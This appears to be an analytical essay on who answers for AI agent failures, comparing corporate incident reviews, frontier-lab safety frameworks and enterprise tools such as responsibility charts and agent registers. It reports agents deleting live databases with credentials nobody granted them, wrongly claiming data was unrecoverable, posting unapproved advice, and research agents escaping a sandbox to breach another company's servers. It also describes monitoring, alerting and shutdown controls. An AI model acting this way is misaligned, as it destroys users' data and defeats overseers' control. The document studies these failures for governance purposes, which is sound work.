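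The 2026 faults were different from the earlier ones, so they don't show that the earlier repairs failed. But in both years users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. In its 2026 review, Anthropic promises more tests, slower releases and wider staff use of the public version, but it doesn't name anyone responsible for making sure the company notices the next decline before users do.

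### Two deleted databases

In two cases, agents deleted live data using access that users did not know the agents had. The first involved Replit's agent, which builds software from ordinary-language requests. In July 2025 it deleted a database that SaaStr, a community for software businesses, kept on 1,206 executives and a similar number of companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. He had not realized that Replit used a single database for both development and the live application. The agent then wrongly said that the data could not be recovered.

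Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", according to NDTV, and the company began separating development and production databases that weekend. According to Replit's documentation, a published application now gets its own database. Separating the databases is a much better safeguard than another warning.

Nine months later, PocketOS lost its data in a similar way. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem in a test environment, found another credential in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume on Railway. The live database was gone within nine seconds, apparently along with its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. On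 Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware.

Three companies contributed to this. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses and left it in a file. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they did not stop this one. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions made through its API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. That difference was easier to defend when API requests came mostly from scripts, which repeat commands that a person has planned, because an agent may choose a command that nobody planned.

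Crane writes that every Railway credential had unlimited access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already restrict a credential to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Crane was therefore wrong that narrower credentials did not exist. But the ones Railway offered for ordinary use did not restrict which actions they allowed within a project or environment, so a credential for managing web addresses could still delete a database.

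Crane writes that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But another customer had already lost data through the same command on April 13. In antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that customer describes deleting the wrong volume and does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied, apparently soon afterwards, that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The company's support staff therefore seem to have known about something its chief executive thought impossible. The employee answered the customer accurately, but the thread shows no sign that anyone reported the problem to the people who could change the API.

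Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API within days of the PocketOS deletion. This fix also helps with a problem Huang (2026) describes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. Huang argues that people writing post-mortems ask who gave an agent too much authority, when they should ask at what level people gave that authority. PocketOS authorized a task and its credential allowed individual operations, but nobody authorized the outcome. Huang's criticism fits the two deletions well, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's review, both of which examine choices made before release.

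Huang favours tools that have users approve a desired end state before work begins. Railway's delay on deletions requires less of the user, because it works even when nobody has specified the outcome, as long as someone notices the deletion in time. It would not have helped at Meta, where people had already seen the data and undoing a change could not reverse that.

### "User error" at Amazon

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused the Kiro outage. According to The Decoder, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, and that the agent chose to delete an environment and rebuild it. This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a senior AWS employee as saying the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

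Amazon replied that "user error" was the cause, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon called it brief but did not say how long it lasted, and did not address in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete anything. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

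Madeleine Clare Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" offers a way to test this explanation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its designers. At Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, much of the blame fell on operators whose readings had misled them.

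Some of this fits Amazon's explanation, in which the company blames the person using Kiro rather than the tool, which it also sells. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the company's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely, so engineers may have felt pressure to rely on Kiro. The misconfigured role was also a "user error" only if the user configured it. If a platform team had granted the role, the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could delete.

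It is harder to judge how much control the engineers had, and Amazon's statement does not settle it. If they turned off Kiro's requests for approval, or approved its plan without reading it, they had a real chance to prevent the outage and deserve some of the blame. If they had good reason to think that the role could not delete a live environment, Elish's description fits them much better.

Blaming the AI for the outage would be no better. Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability, and nobody can demand an explanation from Kiro. Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, because the agent's plan would have failed without them. But Kiro apparently used the engineer's permissions instead of a narrower set of its own, and blaming either the user or the AI leaves out the people who allowed that.

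Meta's explanation focuses even more on one employee. According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Futurism reported that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

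In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". ITPro's account suggests this was the engineer who asked the question. If so, "known better" is a strange standard, because people ask questions when they don't know the answer. The criticism has some basis, since the engineer knew the reply came from a bot and could have checked it. But it omits the agent's unapproved post and the access controls that let one person's mistake expose so much.

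Amazon responded to the Kiro outage by requiring another person to review access to live systems. After later outages on its retail website, a senior vice president proposed that more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026). These reviews could catch dangerous changes if the reviewers have time to understand them, but reviewers without that time may only end up taking the blame when a change fails.

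### Blameless reviews and the people who must answer

Many software companies try to avoid this kind of blame by holding blameless post-incident reviews. Staff reconstruct the failure, ask why each action seemed sensible to the person who took it, and agree on fixes. They usually refer to people by role, and the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. The justification is Reason's argument that punishment discourages people from reporting problems.

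Amazon has used its own review process, Correction of Error, for more than two decades, and says it reviews even incidents that customers don't notice. In a blameless review, "user error" would prompt more questions, starting with why the engineer's role was too broad.

Critics object that if nobody is blamed for a failure, nobody has to answer for it. OpenAI's review of the ChatGPT update partly supports this objection. OpenAI writes "we decided to launch the model", which admits the mistake but doesn't identify whose role it was to make that decision. In a review without blame, a manager who overruled the testers would get the same protection as an engineer who mistyped a command.

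Defenders can reply that accountability in Bovens's sense requires an explanation and possible consequences, but not blame. The consequences might include losing the right to make certain decisions or having to report every month until a repair works. Reviewers can also name people in a blameless review when they assign future duties. At the retailer, they could make the head of payments responsible for adding a purchase-date check by December 1 and reporting to the executive over all three teams. A company that promises not to punish honest mistakes can still discipline people for recklessness.

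This reply works only if someone with authority reads the review and follows up on it. If teams write a review, agree on repairs among themselves and file it, they have explained themselves only to one another.

There is also less reason to protect people who made deliberate decisions than people who made slips. An engineer who admits to a slip gives the company information it might never get otherwise. A launch decision should already be on record, so the company loses much less by asking the responsible manager to defend it. Companies could reasonably keep engineers' names out of a review while identifying, at least internally, who accepted a known risk.

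Freedom from blame also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning. The Railway employee who explained the missing safeguard did so openly, but Railway seems to have needed someone whose job was to collect such reports and get the API changed.

### How far to trust a company's own account

OpenAI, Anthropic and Railway published detailed reviews of their failures. Amazon published a rebuttal to a newspaper, and Meta commented publicly only through a spokesperson. Outsiders therefore know about the Amazon and Meta incidents mainly from anonymous employees and leaked documents. These employees may have grievances or know only part of the story. Amazon calls the Financial Times' claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

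Companies' accounts are most believable when outsiders can check the details or when the companies admit something embarrassing. Anthropic gave dates and version numbers that customers could compare with their own experience. Railway's description of its API matches what its employee had told the earlier customer. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that its testers had noticed something its metrics didn't show.

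Their claims about intentions should be read with more caution. Anthropic writes, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Yet it deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning after its own tests showed that this made the results slightly less intelligent. The statement is defensible because the company changed a product setting, not the model, but a customer would see little difference. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also rejected the charge that it had not been transparent, and pointed to its review. The company had explained the new setting to users when it introduced it, but the full review came about seven weeks later.

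Reassurances about the future are also hard to check. Abdelwahab writes that an agent using Railway's newer connection for AI tools cannot "go rogue", because it can use only a fixed set of tools. Cooper had sounded just as certain about the deletion, according to Crane. A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do, but the refund agent had only a few tools and still lost $600,000.

An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weaker evidence still. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, and Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent had admitted to panicking. Replit's agent had also been wrong about whether the data was recoverable. A model asked to explain itself will usually give a plausible answer, whether or not it describes the real cause, so a log of the commands the agent ran is much better evidence.

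Even internal documents can change before outsiders see them. In March 2026, Amazon's retail division called a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note listed new uses of generative AI, without fully established safeguards, as a contributing factor. According to Fortune (2026), which cites the Financial Times, someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a document for the meeting. The deletion may have hidden an awkward finding or corrected a claim that staff could not support. An auditor who saw only the final version would not know that anyone had suspected AI.

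Many failures probably never become public. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have kept quiet about problems that so many users had noticed, and Crane told the PocketOS story himself. But Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the Kiro outage, and Meta's data stayed inside the company, so without leaks both incidents might have stayed secret. Customers gave two of the three known early warnings in these cases, but that proportion is a poor guide to failures in general, because companies have little reason to announce the ones they catch themselves.

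## How AI labs decide who owns a risk

Companies' reviews of their failures rarely identify who had the authority to make the crucial decision. The big AI labs have published policies for managing the risks of their most capable models, which settle part of this question in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight.

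A good way to test a policy for assigning risks is to follow one risk through it. Suppose a lab is training a research model it never intends to release, and agents running the model start looking for ways out of their test environment. Someone has to judge how serious this is, someone has to decide whether training continues, and someone else should be able to overrule that decision.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

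Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether a model has reached a "High" threshold, meaning it could make existing dangers much worse, or a "Critical" one, meaning it could create a new kind of danger. It then reviews the planned safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or adding to them.

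The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Company leaders also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. They can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

A good argument for this arrangement is that one person who decides alone can't later blame a committee. Braham and van Hees showed how sharing a decision can make responsibility harder to locate. But the chief executive must also think about revenue and launch dates, and OpenAI's executives gave launch dates as the reason when two employees complained about poor monitoring. Advisers whom those executives can dismiss at will are in a weak position to insist on a delay.

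The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the people who make these decisions. It also oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The committee can demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse their decisions. This gives directors real power over a launch that takes weeks to prepare, but much less over a decision to restart a test, because they would have to hear about it before they could intervene.

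### How three other labs divide the decision

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree that a model's safeguards are good enough, which gives the officer something close to a veto. The officer also approves relevant training decisions, receives staff reports of possible breaches of the policy and tells the board about serious ones.

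In October 2024, Anthropic gave this post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore a founder, but a chief science officer in this post must judge research they also help to lead. Anthropic also loosened the policy itself in February 2026 by softening an earlier commitment to pause development, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

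Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework names three that might approve a plan for a dangerous model: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework lists them using "such as" and "and/or", so it does not specify which must approve a given plan.

xAI's 2025 risk management framework comes closest to naming risk owners in the sense used here. It provides for an owner for each kind of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also describes shutting a system down if leaving it running would make a catastrophe much more likely, but it doesn't specify whether the risk owner may order this. An owner without that right would be like the pool technician who could not close the pool.

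| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff who test models and safeguards | Staff who test models | Staff, with an owner for each kind of risk |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, in reports to the two deciders | Staff, in a response plan | Not specified |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more councils | Not specified |
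| Who can stop training or testing | Chief executive, and now responders to severe alerts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | The company, with no post named |
| Who checks the deciders | Board and its safety committee | Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework is working | Mainly outside reviewers and staff who report concerns |

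The table describes published rules, and labs may have more detailed ones that they keep private.

### Dangerous tests that the rules barely covered

Most of these rules take effect when a lab wants to release a model. OpenAI's framework also covers powerful agents used only inside the company, and Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use in September 2025.

At OpenAI, a model rated High for cybersecurity needs strong security throughout development, but it needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour only for "large-scale internal deployment". It is unclear whether the research model behind the Hugging Face breach would have met that threshold, since only a few staff used it but the company ran tens of thousands of agents in July. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in unclear cases, so it could have settled the question if asked.

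The framework also makes tests more dangerous without specifically assigning anyone to contain them. To learn what a malicious user could achieve, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but the model may be at its most dangerous before anyone makes any of the decisions that the framework assigns.

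OpenAI knew how to pause a model used internally. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* quotes a company post about restoring limited staff access to models that can work for long periods. OpenAI published the post the day before it disclosed the breach. Before restoring access, it tested new safeguards and found that they caught considerably more misbehaviour, but it did not apply the same caution to its hacking tests.

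OpenAI also had a written incident plan, but such a plan helps only once someone recognizes an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for rating an incident's severity and notifying the right teams, and includes employees' warnings among the ways to detect one. It also lists sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections, among the company's protections. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on May 28, two days after agents had found a way around those limits.

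### A danger without a threshold

OpenAI had foreseen something very like the breach. Its 2025 framework warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could weaken the company's ability to control every other risk. But OpenAI put long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in the framework's "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds of their own. These abilities mainly trigger extra requirements for models that have already crossed a threshold in another area.

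The framework is also meant for disasters, and defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither the message board nor the breach came close to this. Reason's research suggests that organizations learn about their latent conditions from small failures, so a policy that concentrates on disasters leaves much of the useful evidence to whichever team happens to find it.

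Even the thresholds leave room for argument, so whoever interprets the wording has much of the power to decide. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can develop working attacks of "all severity levels" against many well-protected systems. An expert told Fortune it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough to count. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes its attention to misbehaviour during internal use but argues that it isn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

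### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

After the breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. This addresses how the warnings were lost in the summer, when each group saw part of the problem.

For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, a responder who was unsure could let a run continue. On July 19, staff began stopping the hacking tests more than five and a half hours after the alert. Under the new rule, they would have had to act about five hours sooner.

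The rule also means that a shortage of responders delays research instead of reducing safety. In a hypothetical example, six severe alerts arrive at once, and two responders each need 20 minutes to investigate one. They can clear only two before the deadline, so the runs that triggered the other four must pause. These delays give research managers a reason to hire more responders or improve the alerts, but also a reason to argue that fewer alerts deserve the top rating.

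The June 27 alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but on-call staff thought the test could continue. If "false positive" includes accurate alerts that seem harmless, the same people could make the same decision today. In a similar case at Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

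OpenAI has also widened its monitoring, having previously kept a close watch on only its "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20% more computing power. With the responders' 30 minutes added, a dangerous run might continue for about an hour. The agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers, so an hour would have been fast enough in July, but it might not be for a faster attack.

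*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. The automatic stop is more valuable, because most of the delay in July came before anyone gave an order.

### A pause for the Astra model

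OpenAI's rules faced a second test in August. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had decided it could not rule out a Critical rating for its new model, Astra, because the model had done so well in hacking tests. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra while the rating was still only a possibility.

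OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. These costly steps show that executives could stop training when they chose to. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI itself had written the standard, rated the model and judged the safeguards.

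Two later changes could make such judgments easier to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This would move an important decision from release to training, where the trouble with the message board began. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise the practice.

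In November, OpenAI brought four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, into the company as assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, sets out procedures for conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, disputes and publication. If the assessors can publish an unwelcome finding, directors will no longer have to rely entirely on what executives tell them.

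### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

While OpenAI was tightening these rules, it was reorganizing the people who assess catastrophic risks. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the original 2023 framework, set up a dedicated preparedness team for this work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, but OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

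Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides of the disagreement describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams lead the work on separate subjects. OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, while Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture.

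These three subjects match the framework's three main categories, so each category has a clear leader. Agents that secretly pass notes to one another don't fit any of them well. But the three leaders report to the same manager, which by Faverge's reasoning should make it easier to decide who handles an awkward case. The engineers who ran the package service probably reported to someone else, so the hardest gap to close may be outside the safety department.

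The breach came before the reorganization, so the reorganization can't explain it. The old team still existed in May, June and early July, when the warnings got lost.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The August pauses support OpenAI's reply. But new rules may not fix the culture Robinson criticized, because an employee with the right to stop a run is unlikely to use it if they expect trouble for doing so. One former employee's judgment can't establish how common that fear is. A better measure would be how often junior staff stop runs and what happens to those employees afterwards.

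### Anthropic's freeze and its 150 engineers

Anthropic began its largest changes before it knew about its own test breaches. In April, its security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

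These moves are better evidence than a response to the July incidents would be, because they show a security team redirecting other departments without pressure from a public scandal. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes them alongside the pauses that followed those incidents, which could make them look like part of the same response. Exit criteria are useful too, because they stop a manager from declaring the work finished when a launch is due. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

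In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. Staff had been building them faster than the company could check them. Over about a month, specialist teams rebuilt the underlying software while owners tested and repaired their own environments. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could return to training. The company found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

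The April work had largely failed to cover evaluations. After stopping its hacking tests in July, Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then added a monitor that can block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. Some environments still needed a manual review at the end of August.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it handles risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is a lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's framework.

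SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, with monthly updates to the person who reported and regular reports to directors. It doesn't require a company to name an owner for each risk. The reporting channel could help when managers ignore a warning, but it would probably have helped less with the message board in May, since few people would have recognized it as a possible catastrophe.

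The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks companies to assign four kinds of responsibility before anything goes wrong, and suggests who might hold them.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested holder |
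|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company handles risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Heads of research and product, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements work | Head of internal audit, or an outside assessor |

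This division resembles the three lines model that many large companies use. It would make the head of research the obvious owner of the escaping research model, and the head of research would then divide the work among the managers of particular research areas. A package service that every area shares could still end up without an owner, so somebody would have to assign it separately.

OpenAI's public account is much less specific. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release. A regulator can learn from this which company to contact, but not which manager was responsible for keeping agents inside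 their sandbox. The document is only a public summary, and the full version may name individuals.

### Central safety teams and owners inside teams

A central safety team is somewhat independent of the people whose work it judges, and it can compare reports from different parts of the company. But it can be too far from the work to notice a problem, and other teams may assume it is dealing with risks it has never heard of. Owners inside research and product teams know their systems and can change them quickly, but they have deadlines, and each sees only part of the company's work.

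OpenAI's experience shows that a central team is not enough, because the warnings never reached anyone who combined them. Anthropic's experience suggests that local owners need an outside check, since the company found problems in more than a tenth of its training environments only when it stopped to look. Its reviewers then wrongly dismissed some warnings, so the outside check also needs review. Neither case is a controlled comparison, and nobody has shown that labs with either structure have fewer failures.

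The EU code sensibly asks for both managers who own risks and a central risk team. Research and product managers should own the risks they can reduce themselves, and the central team should own the risks that arise between their groups, such as agents using a shared service to escape containment. The central team would need access to every group's alerts and the authority to keep a run stopped.

The rights to stop and restart a run should also belong to different people. A lab can let any responder stop a run, much as the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, because an unnecessary stop usually means losing some hours of research. A mistaken restart can let agents into another company's servers, so restarting should need approval from someone who has seen every team's evidence and whose own project isn't waiting for the results. OpenAI hasn't said publicly who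 will approve restarts.

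## How companies that deploy agents assign owners

Most companies that use agents don't train their own models, so they have no safety framework like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They assign owners with ordinary management tools: charts of who does what, registers, access controls, release approvals and audits. These are useful, but the kitchen appliance retailer with the refund agent could have used them all and still lost $600,000.

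### A chart with no empty cells

A responsibility chart lists tasks and shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each one. Managers often call it a RACI chart, after the initials. "Responsible" here means doing the work, and "accountable" means answering for the result. By convention, only one person can be accountable for a task. People can use the chart to see whom to ask, and an empty cell shows work that nobody has taken on.

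The retailer's chart might have looked like this.

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy documents | Data team | Head of data | Lawyers | Product team |
| Issue the refund permission | Platform team | Head of payments | Security staff | Product team |
| Write the agent's instructions | Product team | Product manager | Customer support | Platform team |
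| Test the agent before release | Product engineers | Product manager | Platform team | Customer support |
| Keep the agent running | Platform team | Head of platform | Product team | Customer support |

Every task in the chart has an owner, but no row requires the agent to pay a refund only if the policy for that purchase allows it. That outcome depends on the first three rows together, and a manager who makes a chart by dividing up the work is unlikely to think of it. During the October weekend, each owner could truthfully have reported no problems, because the documents were available, the credential was secure, customers were getting quick answers and the software was running without errors.

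Singapore's government offers companies a starting point for such a chart. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry in January, stresses that humans are ultimately accountable for what agents do. The framework, which IMDA revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, is guidance and not law. It divides duties inside a firm among four groups:

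- Senior decision makers set the goals, the permitted uses and the process for escalating problems.
- Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agent.
- Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and try to break the system.
- Users follow the rules and report faults.

This is only an illustration, but nobody in it is accountable for the combined result. PwC Singapore comes closer to assigning that responsibility. Besides the use case owner, it has a technology risk team that advises on controls and a central group that builds and monitors the system, and staff must check a draft before using it. That check probably provides much of the protection, because an expert reads each draft before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody reviewed the retailer's refunds before the money left.

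### Questions that reveal a missing duty

A more careful method is to start with the duties that safety requires and then identify the people who hold them. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) write each duty in the form "Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission. An asterisk marks anything an AI system does, so "the refund agent is responsible for paying the refund*" describes the agent's task without suggesting that the agent deserves blame.

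The analyst links these statements to related tasks and resources, then goes through a list of ways each duty could fail. Ryan and colleagues adapted the list from earlier research on safety-critical work, in which researchers asked whether duties were unassigned, duplicated or not communicated, and whether people might carry them out early, late or never. Here is how some of those questions might apply to the refund agent.

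| Question | Duty | What the retailer would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Is it unassigned? | Remove the old policy when it no longer covers any purchase | Nobody had this duty |
| Is it duplicated? | Watch the agent after release | The platform team watched for errors and the product team for complaints, so each could leave odd payments to the other |
| Did anyone communicate it? | Tell the data team that software will pay customers based on its documents | The product team had not |
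| Could it happen late or never? | Bring in a person to check an older order | It happened only if the customer asked |

Ryan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a fatal collision between an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and on a system that predicts complications in patients with diabetes. They acknowledge that nobody could document every decision that affects safety in a complex system. Their examples show that the method can reveal unclear duties, but not that companies using it have fewer accidents. The method also works only if someone thinks of the right duty to write down. For the retailer, an hour-long meeting of all three teams would probably have been enough.

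### Registers and identities

A company has to know which agents it has before it can assign owners to them. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. Some of the specialists' companies had let employees create thousands of agents with simple tools. Nearly all the specialists wanted a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so their employer benefits if companies decide they need a register.

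They also propose an "agent card" for each entry, listing the agent's tools, inputs, outputs, level of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. A dependency graph shows which other agents and tools each agent relies on. Access matters because, as one healthcare specialist explained, an employee who is allowed to see patient records can create an agent that has the same permissions, then share it with a colleague who isn't allowed to see them. The colleague can then get the records through the agent.

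A register of this kind would have listed the product manager as the refund agent's owner, the agent's status as "active", and its abilities as searching documents and making payments. All of this would have been correct, but it would not have shown that a policy was outdated. The dependency graph would have been more useful, because someone who saw a line running from a document store to the payment system might have asked who kept the documents accurate.

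Registers also go out of date when an owner changes jobs or staff create agents without telling anyone. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity from one central system. A company can use that system to enforce its register by not renewing the credential of any agent without a current owner. The agent then stops working until someone agrees to own it.

Credentials can limit losses as well as identify agents. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's collection of cases, an agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

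Suppose the retailer normally paid $40,000 in refunds over a long weekend and had capped the agent at $50,000. The agent would have stopped at the cap, limiting the loss to at most $50,000, less than a tenth of the actual loss. Some legitimate refunds would also have been delayed until staff returned, but that seems acceptable.

A register of agents can still leave out the rules those agents follow. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "rule debt" for the work that builds up when a company's decision rules move out of its official systems and into agents' instructions. A rule written in a prompt may lack the owner, version history and test that a rule in a payment system usually has. The product team's instruction to settle complaints in one conversation was a rule about spending the retailer's money, though most people would have taken it for customer service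 advice.

### Release gates

At a release gate, a team presents evidence that its agent is ready, and reviewers approve the agent, reject it or allow it with limits. The evidence a company requires can depend on the risk. Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's collection, scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

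| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act without an engineer, with a sample audited every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnose the fault and act if an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but a retailer that scored refunds one at a time would probably put a $150 payment in the lowest-risk group. An audit every two weeks would then come long after the weekend. The score should reflect how much the agent could lose before anyone checks, which was $600,000 for the refund agent.

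Timing causes another problem. Suppose the retailer released the agent on May 5, and a tester first asked it to refund a blender bought 70 days earlier, in late February. The agent would have been right to pay, because the old 90-day policy still covered purchases made before March. By July the same test would have shown a fault, although nobody had changed the agent, its permissions or its documents.

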